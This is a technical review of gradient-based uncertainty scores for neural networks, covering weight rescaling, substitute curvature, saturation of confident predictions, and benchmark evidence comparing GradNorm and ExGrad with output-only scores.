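When all four weights equal 1, the derivatives at the input (1, 0) are relu(u₁x₁) = 1 with respect to v₁ and v₁x₁ = 1 with respect to u₁, and the second unit contributes nothing. The squared gradient norm is therefore 2, and by symmetry it is also 2 at (0, 1). Changing u₁ to 10 and v₁ to 0.1 keeps their product at 1, so the network still gives the same output for every input. However, the squared norm at (1, 0) rises to 10² + 0.1² = 100.01, while at (0, 1) it is still 2. Rescaling the second unit instead would give 2 at (1, 0) and 100.01 at (0, 1). The plain norm can therefore rank either input as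 more uncertain, even though the function is the same.

A defender of the norm can reply that training would not end at such lopsided weights. Weight decay adds (λ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss for each unit. Among all pairs with the same product uv, this penalty is smallest when u and v are equally large. Ordinary gradient descent also moves the weights towards that balance. Write s for the derivative of the loss with respect to f at a training input x that activates the unit. When the learning rate is small, the weights follow

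du/dt = −s·v·x − λu

dv/dt = −s·u·x − λv

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v and subtracting them cancels the terms that contain the data, which leaves

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²)

The imbalance u² − v² keeps its initial value throughout training unless weight decay is used. Weight decay multiplies it by exp(−2λt), where λ is the decay coefficient and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If λ is 0.0005 and the learning rate is 0.1, an imbalance of 99.99 falls to about 0.67 after 50,000 steps. The reply is therefore reasonable for a network of this kind trained with weight decay for long enough.

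This argument is weaker for many modern networks. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the terms that contain the data no longer cancel. Weights before a normalisation layer have no other weights to balance them. Defazio showed that their scale, and therefore the size of their gradient, depends on the learning rate and the weight decay.

Balancing the network also doesn't make the gradient norm reflect which inputs the training data covered. Suppose the training set has many examples at (1, 0) and none at (0, 1). The balanced network gives both inputs a squared gradient norm of 2, although the data determine the prediction only at (1, 0). Local ensembles with m = 1 give (1, 0) a score of zero, because the gradient there is exactly the direction that the data constrained, and give (0, 1) a positive score. Rescaling the network can change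 the size of the positive score, but not which input scores higher.

### Curvature estimated from substitute data

If the training data are private, a user who wants to weight the gradient has to estimate the curvature from other data. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this can be worse than no weighting. Parameters that the network uses on the substitute data appear well constrained, and all the others appear poorly constrained, regardless of which ones the real training data constrained.

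Their first test uses two-dimensional classification problems in which the top and bottom halves of the input space mirror each other. They estimated the curvature from the training points in only one half, then divided the average uncertainty in the top half by that in the bottom half. For a problem with concentric rings, this ratio was 0.05 with data from the top half and 19.1 with data from the bottom half. The plain norm gave 1.06, close to the correct value of 1. On another problem, in which opposite quadrants share a label, the plain norm gave 1.45.

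The second test uses a real but small language model, DistilBERT, which the group trained to sort messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, into 20 topics. They then estimated the curvature of the last layer from 200 messages in a single subject area (science, computers, recreation, or politics and religion). The reference score uses the curvature estimated from all of these messages together. The table gives each uncertainty score's rank correlation with the reference score, and how much the ratio of the two scores varies across subject areas. This variation would be zero if the scores differed only by a constant factor.

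| Curvature used | Rank correlation | Variation across areas |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample of all four areas | 0.984 | 0.13 |
| None (plain gradient norm) | 0.979 | 0.21 |
| One area only | 0.920 to 0.962 | 0.33 to 0.60 |

Each single-area estimate had its lowest relative uncertainty in the area it came from. Combining areas sometimes helped, but of the ten possible pairs and triples, the appendix lists only two with a lower variation than the plain norm, and one triple had a variation of 0.54. A user who does not know the training data cannot tell which combination is safe to use.

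The design of this test favours the plain norm, however. A Fisher matrix estimated from n messages can constrain at most n directions. If the reference pooled the four sets of 200 messages, it constrained at most 800 of the layer's 15,380 directions and kept the isotropic prior in the rest, so it weighted most directions almost equally, as the plain norm does. The single-area substitutes were also deliberately narrow, and the representative sample did better than the plain norm. The experiment supports a warning against narrow substitute data, but it does not show that the plain norm gives results close to those from the curvature of the full training set.

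Grünefeld and colleagues also claim that the error of the plain norm has no structure that depends on the data. If Σᵢᵢ is the true variance of weight i, and both methods ignore correlations between weights, the remaining error of the plain norm is

Σᵢ gᵢ²(Σᵢᵢ − 1)

This error depends on the training data because the true variances do. In the regression example it is 9 × (0.01 − 1) = −8.91 at (3, 0), which the data cover well, and zero at (0, 1). Weighting by a bad substitute for the curvature can be even less accurate than using the plain norm. Suppose a user estimates the curvature from a hundred inputs at (0, 1) and one at (1, 0), the reverse of the real training set. The estimated variances are then 9 at (3, 0) and 0.01 at (0, 1), a ratio of 900. The true ratio is 0.09, and the plain norm gives 9.

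### Whether the covariance of a large model is close to the identity

The case for isotropy in large models rests on measurements of deep networks, which typically find high curvature in a few directions and near-zero curvature in a vast number of others. Before inverting the curvature matrix, practitioners add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. The inverse is then about 1/λ in every direction where the curvature is far below λ. Grünefeld and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that damping was so much larger than the curvature in large language models that the inverse was effectively a multiple of the identity. Grünefeld and colleagues add that weight decay corresponds to an isotropic prior, which determines the posterior in any direction that the data do not constrain.

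The argument covers most directions, but a prediction's variance depends on the directions in which its own gradient points. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has a million weights and that training reduced the variance from 1 to 0.01 in only 100 directions. The covariance equals the identity in 99.99% of directions. Now take a familiar input whose gradient has a squared length of 4, with 99% of it in those 100 directions, and an unfamiliar one whose gradient has a squared length of 1, all of it elsewhere. The variances are

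4 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.08

1 × 1 = 1

By the plain norm, the familiar input is four times as uncertain as the other, although its variance is less than a tenth as large. Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that such concentration is realistic, since 200 directions contained more than 99% of the gradient's squared length for a typical familiar image. This evidence is only indirect, because the gradient they measured differs from the prediction gradient. But the low-dimensional structure that makes most directions alike also makes familiar gradients likely to lie in the directions that differ.

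Damping also has two meanings. If λ is the strength of the prior, 1/λ is a posterior variance. If someone chose λ to keep a calculation stable, a damped inverse close to the identity reflects that choice, not the posterior.

Grünefeld and colleagues also cite practical evidence from Zhdanov and colleagues (2025), who replaced the curvature in a last-layer Laplace approximation with the identity and detected OOD inputs better than with three standard curvature estimates. In data attribution, which traces a model's output back to individual training examples, methods that omit the curvature often do as well as those that include it. These results are a good reason to try the plain norm, but testing whether it approximates the posterior variance requires comparing the two.

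### Comparison with sampled posteriors

Grünefeld and colleagues made this comparison on small artificial problems, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can sample the posterior. The table gives the rank correlations between the sampled variance and two estimates, the squared gradient norm and the Laplace approximation gᵀΣg:

| Problem | Gradient norm | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
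| Two classes, opposite quadrants | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.97 | not reported |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.91 | not reported |
| Several classes, rings | 0.97 | not reported |
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear regression | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The weighting clearly matters in nonlinear regression but makes little difference in the two-class problems, even where both the weighted and unweighted estimates are poor. The errors in those problems must come mainly from the linear approximation around a single peak of the posterior, which both estimates use.

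Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the small effect in classification to the sigmoid function at the output. With two classes, the prediction gradient is p(1 − p)∇z, so both estimates contain the factor p²(1 − p)². This factor is about 640 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, which can easily outweigh differences in the weighting. It also makes the high correlations less convincing, because a score computed from p alone might reproduce much of the ranking. Grünefeld and colleagues do not report how well p(1 − p) tracks the sampled epistemic variance.

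They then varied the size of the network on a two-class problem with rings. The rank correlation was 0.97 with 12 weights, fell to 0.66 with about 17,000, and rose to 0.87 with about a million. They describe the curve as U-shaped and attribute the recovery to the growing number of directions constrained only by the prior. The curve is uneven, with values of 0.89, 0.68 and 0.82 at three successive sizes before the minimum. The separate two-class test with rings gave 0.44, lower than any point on the curve, so details of the set-up other than size must also matter a great deal.

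To reach larger networks, the group replaced Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. On a problem with four clusters and 4,000 training examples, they tested networks with 132 to about 67 million weights. The rank correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 at every size, which left little room for improvement. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the relative sizes of the scores, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, returned to 0.79 at about 270,000 weights, and ended at 0.70 for the largest network. This does not fit the group's statement that the trend is "monotonically improving". Variational inference is also a less demanding reference than sampling because, like the gradient norm, it ignores other peaks of the posterior and correlations between weights.

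### From millions of weights to billions

The language models that Grünefeld and colleagues later use have about 1 billion to 14 billion weights, roughly 15 to 200 times as many as the largest network in the variational test and 1,000 to 13,000 times as many as the largest in the sampled test. The test problems also had only two-dimensional inputs and a handful of classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

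The explanation for the recovery may not apply to language models either. In both scaling studies, the correlation began to recover once the network had more weights than training examples, but language models usually have fewer weights than training tokens. The later tests included the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Tokens from the same text are far from independent, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but it is not obvious that such a model has enough weights relative to its training data for the correlation to recover.

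The evidence supports using the plain norm as a rough ranking within one classifier when the training data are missing and the only alternative is a narrow substitute, but not reading it as a posterior variance in a model with billions of weights. The question-answering tests cannot provide that support, because they measure whether answers are correct rather than how much plausible weight settings disagree. OLMo, another of the group's four models, allows a more direct test because its developers published the training data. One could estimate the curvature from a broad sample of those data, at least for some layers, and check whether the weighted and unweighted scores rank the same answers as uncertain.

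## Unfamiliar inputs that give small gradients

Wang and Ji's theorem does not determine how large the gradients of unfamiliar inputs are. These gradients can be small because a network may be confident about such inputs, and confidence alone shrinks the prediction gradient.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

With two classes, the prediction gradient is p(1 − p)∇z, where z is the logit, so its squared length is

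‖∇p‖² = p²(1 − p)² ‖∇z‖²

The factor ‖∇z‖² measures how strongly the weights affect the logit, and it is the part that might reveal an unfamiliar input. The other factor depends only on the prediction. It shrinks 638-fold as p goes from 0.5 to 0.99, an effect called saturation.

Four example inputs show how saturation changes the ranking. In each example, the posterior over the weights is an isotropic Gaussian with σ² = 1 and the logit is linear in the weights, so the posterior variance of the logit is exactly ‖∇z‖². Numerical integration then gives the true variance of p, which the score is meant to estimate.

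| Input | p | ‖∇z‖² | Score ‖∇p‖² | True variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Familiar, noisy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.043 |
| Unfamiliar, undecided | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.099 |
| Unfamiliar, confident | 0.99 | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.18 |

The familiar noisy input scores more than six times as high as the unfamiliar confident one, even though the weights affect the unfamiliar input's logit a hundred times as strongly. The unfamiliar confident input is the most uncertain of the four when measured by true variance.

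Other gradient scores have the same weakness. The norm of the loss gradient for the predicted label is (1 − p)‖∇z‖, which is 0.5 for the familiar noisy input and 0.1 for the unfamiliar confident one. GradNorm uses the norm |p − ½|·‖∇z‖ and treats inputs with small values as unfamiliar. The unfamiliar confident input has the largest value of the four, 4.9, so GradNorm ranks it as the most familiar.

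With more than two classes, ExGrad's last-layer form contains the factor Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which Igoe and colleagues interpret as the summed variances of separate yes-or-no variables, one per class. With ten classes, this factor is 0.9 for a uniform prediction and 0.02 when one class has a probability of 0.99.

### Where the linear approximation fails

In the four-input example, the posterior is isotropic and has a single peak, so the error comes entirely from replacing the logistic function with a straight line. For the unfamiliar confident input, the logit has a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 10. The logistic function is nearly flat at 4.6, where its slope is 0.0099. When a weight setting lowers the logit by one standard deviation, to −5.4, p falls from 0.99 to 0.89 under the straight-line approximation, but its actual value is 0.004.

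About a third of the plausible weight settings give this input a negative logit and so predict the other class. The average prediction is 0.67, and 0.18 of the total variance of 0.22 is epistemic. From the trained weights, Grünefeld and colleagues' method would estimate 0.0098 for the epistemic part and 0.0099 for the aleatoric part. The straight line can also overestimate the variance. For the unfamiliar undecided input it gives 0.25, the largest variance a probability can have, while the true value is 0.099.

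Whether this makes the ranking wrong depends on σ². With σ² = 0.01 instead of 1, the logit of the unfamiliar confident input has a variance of 1, and the true variance of p is 0.0004. The familiar noisy input then has a true variance of 0.0006, so the score correctly ranks it as the more uncertain of the two. σ² does not affect the order of the scores, but it can change the order of the true variances they estimate.

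### Taking the gradient of the logit instead

One remedy is to drop the saturating factor and use ‖∇z‖² as the score. The four inputs then score 1, 1, 4 and 100, so both unfamiliar inputs rank above both familiar ones. The score also no longer rises when a familiar input has a random label.

However, ‖∇z‖² estimates how much the logit varies, and that variation may not change the prediction. Suppose another input has a logit of 40 and the same logit variance of 100. Zero is then four standard deviations away, so only about 3 in 100,000 plausible weight settings predict the other class. The logit score is 100 both for this input and for the earlier one, where a third of the settings predict the other class.

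Training also does not generally make the logit gradient small on familiar inputs. In the last layer, this gradient is the feature vector, which tended to be larger on familiar images in the networks Huang and colleagues studied. Using the size of the last-layer gradient as the measure of uncertainty in those networks would therefore tend to rank familiar images as more uncertain.

With several classes, one also has to choose which logit to differentiate. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the gradient of a single logit includes changes that cannot affect the prediction. Using the gradient of the difference between the two highest logits avoids this problem but ignores the other classes.

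A better calculation uses the straight-line approximation only for the logit, then averages the logistic function over the resulting Gaussian, as in the last column of the table. However, this requires a value for σ², which is unknown.

### Confidence far from the training data

Saturation is a significant problem if a network is usually confident about unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is true of one common type of network. Each ReLU unit either passes its signal on or blocks it. Each pattern of passing and blocking units applies in one convex region of the input space, where the whole network is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

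Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a straight path. There are finitely many regions, and a straight path cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. The lead of the logit with the highest rate grows without bound, so the probability of its class tends to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical coefficients in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Even then, the result can fail for a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate.

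They also started from images of random noise and increased α until the network was 99.9% confident. The median α required was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. These scaled images are not valid, because their pixel values exceed the allowed range, and the theorem does not apply within that range. But when the researchers moved the images back into the range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

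The reasoning behind the theorem about confidence also applies to the parameter gradient. The derivative of the logit with respect to a weight is the weight's input multiplied by a factor from backpropagation. In the final region, this factor is constant and the input to the weight changes linearly with α, so ‖∇z‖ grows at most linearly. But p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, so the product of the two, which is the size of the prediction gradient, tends to zero as the network's input moves away from the data.

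For example, a classifier with a single weight, w = 1, has a logit of α at the input α, and ‖∇z‖ is also α. The score is 0.044 at α = 2, 0.0011 at α = 5 and 0.0000002 at α = 10. If the posterior standard deviation of w is 0.5, about 2.3% of the plausible weights are negative. As α grows, these weights give the other class a probability close to 1, so the true variance of the prediction approaches 0.022 instead of zero.

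Layer normalisation, which most language models use, rescales the features to a roughly fixed size. If it comes just before the output layer, the logits cannot grow without limit, so this proof does not show that the network will be confident on unfamiliar inputs, though it still can be.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, every bump is close to zero, so the prediction is nearly uniform, as it should be for an unfamiliar input. The gradient is also close to zero, because the derivative of a logit with respect to a bump's height is proportional to the bump's value at the input. A gradient score therefore fails to flag these inputs as unfamiliar.

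### When several networks vote

Measuring disagreement directly does not fully solve the problem. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that when a single feature grows without limit, the uncertainty measures for an ensemble or other set of ReLU networks settle at fixed values. This holds for the variance between the networks, the entropy of their average prediction and the mutual information. The proof assumes that the growing feature affects every logit in the final region of every network. This assumption can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis.

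The fixed value can be high or low, depending on how differently the networks extrapolate. If the predicted probability of class 1 approaches 1 in three of five networks and 0 in the other two, the variance settles at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, almost the maximum. If the probability approaches the same limit in all five, the variance settles at zero. In tests on two interlocking half-moons of points, Ulmer and Cinà found large regions of constant uncertainty for an ordinary ensemble. These regions were much less apparent for an anchored ensemble, in which each network's parameters stay close to their own random starting values and the members differ more.

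The same pattern appears with medical records. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) trained models to predict deaths in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. It then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and checked whether the uncertainty scores separated the altered records from the originals. For most models, the AUROC fell as the factor rose and ended far below 50%, because the models became more certain as the records became more extreme. Ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were among the methods that failed.

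The exceptions were the anchored ensemble, Bayes by Backprop (which fits a Gaussian to each weight), and two models of the data's density. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that the anchored ensemble succeeded because its members were more diverse. They attribute Bayes by Backprop's success mainly to underfitting, since it predicted deaths much less accurately than the other models.

### Adversarial images

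An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small change designed to make the network answer wrongly. Whether a gradient score detects it depends on where the attack stops. Just past the decision boundary, p is still near 0.5, so the factor p(1 − p) is large. If the attack continues until p is very close to 0 or 1, the factor becomes tiny.

In *GIT*, Lust and Condurache (2023) tested the favourable case. They adjusted each attack to fool the network on half of the images, which left the attacked images close to the decision boundary. The detector had to separate the network's wrong answers from its right ones, including right answers on attacked images.

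GIT uses more than the gradient at the attacked image. It records the network's answer, passes the image through filters that remove noise, and computes the gradient of the loss at each filtered version with the original answer as the label. If a filter undoes the attack, the probability of the original answer might fall from 0.99 to 0.05. The prediction error then rises from 0.01 to 0.95, and the gradient is large despite the network's initial confidence. GIT combines several filters and an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, while an earlier method, GraN, uses a single filter. Both methods add up the absolute values of the gradient in each layer and pass these sums to a small trained classifier.

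The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last row is ordinary OOD detection with house numbers.

| Test images | GraN | GIT | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM attack | 84.1 | 96.6 | 56.9 |
| BIM attack | 88.7 | 97.9 | 61.2 |
| DeepFool attack | 81.6 | 94.4 | 62.3 |
| CWL2 attack | 91.2 | 98.7 | 68.0 |
| SVHN (OOD) | 65.2 | 76.4 | 57.3 |

GIT did very well on all four attacks but much worse on the house numbers. Lust and Condurache explain that their filters can restore an attacked image to a form the network handles correctly, but cannot turn a house number into an animal. They conclude that gradient methods are better suited to errors close to the decision boundary, and distance-based methods to inputs far from the training data.

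The good results in the table also required training the small classifiers on images from the FGSM attack. When Lust and Condurache trained GIT only on a network's errors on unaltered images, its AUROC for a DenseNet fell from 98.4% to 46.9% on the BIM attack and from 91.8% to 17.0% on DeepFool. Chance is 50%, so an AUROC of 17% means that the relation GIT had learned between gradients and errors was mostly reversed. Even for images near the boundary, a single rule for interpreting the gradients did not work for both natural errors and attacks.

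Hein and colleagues found that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on unaltered test images and 100.0%, after rounding, on attacked ones. Using low confidence as the sign of an attack gave an AUROC of 3.4%, so the network was almost always more confident in an attacked image than in an unaltered one. They did not compute parameter gradients. But in a two-class network, p(1 − p) ranks inputs in the same order as low confidence, so a gradient score could detect such attacks only if ‖∇z‖² rose enough to reverse that ranking.

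### Images close to the training classes

Unfamiliar inputs close to the training data can also produce confident predictions. If an input resembles a training class, the network can apply the features it has learned for that class. For example, a network that has only seen digits may classify a handwritten letter "l" as a 1. Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on MNIST digits and found an average confidence of 82.1% on handwritten letters and 65.4% on pictures of clothing. Using confidence to detect the unfamiliar inputs gave an AUROC of 88.3% for the letters and 97.2% for the clothing.

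Such inputs are also harder to correct for in training. Hein and colleagues trained a second network to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where its confidence was highest. This lowered the average confidence on clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but on letters only from 82.1% to 75.2%. For a CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different classes, the average confidence was 76.4% with or without this training.

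Correcting for saturation would not help a gradient score here. If an "l" activates the same features as a 1, its logit gradient has nearly the same length and direction as that of a 1. Weighting by the parameter covariance would not help either, because the training data have already constrained the weights in that direction. The network may even classify the letter as a 1 under every plausible setting of its weights. This is consistent with GradNorm's poor results in OpenOOD v1.5 on datasets similar to CIFAR-10, although GradNorm did hardly any better on very different datasets.

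### Distance, disagreement and error

In the letter example, the input is new and the answer is wrong, but nearly all the weight settings plausible under the posterior may give that same answer. A user might want a score to detect distance from the training data, disagreement among plausible weight settings, or error. Researchers use one as a test for another because they often occur together, but one can occur without another.

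In the intensive-care records, a patient's distance from the training data was not a reliable guide to prediction errors. One of the two datasets came from a single hospital in Boston and the other from many American hospitals. Ulmer and colleagues found that the two were almost completely separate when plotted in the same feature space, yet models trained on one predicted deaths in the other well. The group also trained models without the Boston hospital's emergency admissions. The uncertainty scores barely distinguished these patients from the others, but the models predicted their deaths less well, with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most of the models on the general test set.

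Grünefeld and colleagues argue that OOD detection is an unfair test of their score because an input can be far from the training data without plausible models disagreeing about it. Epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense depends on which weight settings are plausible, not on distance alone. They give the example of a linear classifier, which in their view cannot be epistemically uncertain about an input far from its boundary, however far that input is from any training point. They cite Ulmer and colleagues as evidence that this mismatch between distance and uncertainty occurs in practice. A low OOD detection result could then mean that the benchmark measures the wrong quantity.

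The general point is sound, but the claim about linear classifiers holds only if the input is far from every plausible boundary, not just the trained one. For example, if a classifier has weights (1, 0), each with a posterior variance of 1, the input (4.6, 8.9) has a logit of 4.6 with a variance of 100. These values match those of the unfamiliar confident input above, so the epistemic variance is 0.18. Doubling the input doubles its distance from the trained boundary but raises the epistemic variance to 0.20, which approaches 0.22 as the input is scaled up further.

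The hospital results also support the argument only partly. They show that common approximations to the posterior fail to detect unusual inputs, but not that models drawn from the true posterior would agree about those inputs. The anchored ensemble succeeded on the altered records, which suggests that ordinary ensembles may understate how much such models disagree, because their members extrapolate too similarly.

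Even if the test judges the score unfairly, the score still does not help a user who wants to be warned of unfamiliar inputs. A hospital that begins to admit a new kind of patient needs to know that its model was not trained on such patients. A low score gives the hospital no such warning, even if it accurately reflects agreement among the plausible weight settings.

That agreement also depends on the assumed class of models. Suppose a classifier takes a single measurement x and was trained on values between −1 and 1. In a linear model with logit wx, let w have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. At x = 100 the logit has mean 500 and standard deviation 50, so practically every plausible weight predicts the same class. If we add a term vx², where v has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 given the training data, the standard deviation of the logit at x = 1 rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. At x =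 100 it rises from 50 to about 1,000, and 31% of the plausible weight settings predict the other class. The linear model's plausible weights agree at x = 100 only because the model assumes that the pattern in the training data continues in a straight line.

The defence also applies to the posterior variance, not the gradient score. At x = 100 the trained logit is 500 in both models, so p(1 − p) is about 10⁻²¹⁷ and the score is effectively zero. This is correct for the linear model. But for the model with the extra term, the true variance is 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the score misses almost all of the disagreement it is meant to measure.

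## Whether gradients tell more than the network's output: evidence from image classifiers

The gradient scores for classifiers all depend partly on the predicted probabilities, which a forward pass already provides. To detect unfamiliar images, one could use the highest probability or the entropy of the prediction and skip the backward pass. Gradients are worth computing only if they separate inputs better than these scores do. Several groups reported between 2018 and 2021 that gradients were competitive or better, but in 2022 Igoe and colleagues argued that the backward pass had contributed nothing.

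### Early results

Oberdiek and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 60,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST, an enlarged version of MNIST, and averaged the results over ten networks, each trained on a different random split of the data. The table shows how well each score separated correctly classified digits from misclassified digits, handwritten letters, shrunken grey CIFAR-10 photographs and random noise, measured by AUROC in percent. The gradient norm is the L2 norm for the predicted label, and the last column is a regularised logistic regression on the entropy and all their gradient statistics.

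| Correct digits against | Highest probability | Entropy | Gradient norm | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified digits | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Letters | 87.6 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Uniform noise | 93.0 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 93.9 |

The gradient norm found errors as well as the highest probability did, but was worse than entropy at detecting all three kinds of unfamiliar image. Its similarity to the highest probability is unsurprising because in the last layer the norm is the size of the features multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the highest probability approaches 1. The combination was slightly better than entropy on letters, but its lead on noise was smaller than the variation between networks. Oberdiek and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the regression. When they trained it on digits alone,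 its AUROC for all the unfamiliar images together was 80.6%, far below entropy's 96.0%. It reached 96.6% only after they added 200 examples each of noise, CIFAR-10 and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) to the training data, and the test also included all three kinds.

Lee and AlRegib reported much larger gains in 2020, but they trained their detector on gradients from the same OOD collections they tested it on. Even so, it did not always have the highest score. For example, when a CIFAR-10 network was tested with small ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar data, the detector's AUROC was 93.2%, compared with 99.7% for the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance from an input's features to those of the training classes. Huang and colleagues later applied the detector to ImageNet, using random noise as the only unfamiliar training examples. Its AUROC averaged 78.3%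 on four collections of real images, compared with 86.3% for GradNorm, although it did better than GradNorm on textures. Because ImageNet is a harder dataset, this result does not show how much of the original success depended on training with the OOD examples.

Lee and AlRegib also trained detectors to recognise corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur or haze, the AUROC was above 99.7% at every severity. On traffic signs, it was 50.2% for the slightest noise and 94.8% for the strongest. They describe corruption as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, so a user of such a detector cannot tell which type of uncertainty it has found. Researchers also disagree about whether flagging such images is a success. The "full-spectrum" tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* count corrupted images of known classes as in-distribution.

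The first strong evidence on a large dataset came from GradNorm in 2021. Huang and colleagues used a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet and tested it on animals and plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and a set of textures. GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.70%. The next-best method was the energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which tends to be larger on familiar inputs. Its average FPR95 was 71.03%. The AUROCs were closer, at 86.3% for GradNorm and 82.7% for the energy score. GradNorm also had the lowest average FPR95 on a different ImageNet network and on small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, it did worse than the energy score on the Places365 scenes for both CIFAR networks.

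GradNorm did worse when it used gradients from more layers. Its FPR95 was 69.35% with gradients from all the weights and 73.5% with gradients from only the first of the network's four blocks. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network also raised the FPR95, from 55.8% to 66.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that gradients may separate familiar from unfamiliar images less well in heavily overparameterised networks.

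### Feature size times output

GradNorm works best in the last layer, where the gradient has its simplest form. Huang and colleagues showed for GradNorm, and Igoe and colleagues for ExGrad, that the L1 score in this layer is the feature size ‖h‖₁ times an output factor that depends only on the predicted probabilities. The output factor is Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C| for GradNorm and 2Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) for ExGrad. Feature size and output factor are both available after a forward pass, so neither score requires backpropagation.

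Neither factor alone explains GradNorm's success on ImageNet. In Huang and colleagues' tests, feature size had an average AUROC of 74.7% and the output factor 81.7%, while their product had 86.3%. Their experiments with temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, are consistent with the formula. As the temperature approaches zero, every prediction becomes certain and the output factor becomes the same for all inputs, so only feature size can affect the ranking. At a temperature of 1/16, GradNorm's AUROC was 74.7%, the same as that of feature size alone.

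Multiplying the two factors helps when they rise or fall together. In this network, familiar images tend to have larger features and more confident predictions, both of which raise GradNorm. Larger features also raise ExGrad, but more confident predictions lower it, so the two effects partly cancel.

### How well the output does alone

Igoe and colleagues tested whether the gradient adds anything to the output factor. They used existing networks trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, with each of the other two datasets as unfamiliar data, giving six pairings. They also repeated the ImageNet test of Huang and colleagues. The table gives average AUROCs in percent, using gradients from the last layer only.

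| Score | Six small pairings | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| GradNorm's output factor | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| ExGrad's output factor | 93.3 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| GradNorm | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| ExGrad | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| Energy × feature size | 89.6 | 87.9 |

On the small pairings, both output factors had higher averages than any gradient score. The best gradient score was ExGrad with all layers, at 92.6%, and each output factor beat it in five of the six pairings. The differences in the averages are small compared with the standard deviations of about 5 to 6 percentage points, but those deviations mostly reflect how much harder some pairings are than others.

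Multiplying by feature size also lowered GradNorm's AUROC in five of the six pairings. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. A researcher who tested only this popular pairing would conclude that GradNorm provides much more information than the output alone.

The result on ImageNet was the opposite. GradNorm did clearly better than any score based on the output alone, so the output does not contain everything that GradNorm uses. But multiplying energy by feature size, which requires no gradient, beat GradNorm on all four collections. Igoe and colleagues raised the AUROC further, to 91.7%, with a different norm of the features, but they chose that norm using the test data. They concluded that GradNorm's strength comes solely from combining features with output.

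They could not explain why ExGrad did so badly on ImageNet. The conflict between its factors is a likely cause, since the output factor alone had an AUROC of 79.9%. But it cannot be the only cause, because the product still reached only 74.8% when they reversed the output factor to agree with feature size. They suspect that the large number of classes contributes.

### The feature-extraction hypothesis

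Igoe and colleagues also questioned what they call the feature-extraction hypothesis, Lee and AlRegib's explanation for gradient scores. It holds that most of a deep network extracts features that should already work well on familiar inputs, so an input that requires a large change to the network must be new. If so, the earlier layers should contain much of the evidence, and gradients from the whole network should work better than those from the last layer. In the six small pairings, ExGrad's average AUROC was nearly the same either way, and GradNorm's fell from 90.6% with the last layer to 89.2% with all layers. This agrees with the larger drop on ImageNet.

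They then designed a score, BatchGrad, for a more direct test. A network can fit an artificial label at one image without learning anything general, so they added training images that it must continue to classify correctly. BatchGrad takes one training image xᵢ with label yᵢ from each class and adds their gradients to that of the new image x:

S_BG = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ(x) + b‖₁, where b = Σᵢ ∇ log p_{yᵢ}(xᵢ)

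The average AUROC was 92.5% with gradients from the last layer and 78.7% with gradients from all layers, although the hypothesis implies that using all layers should work better here.

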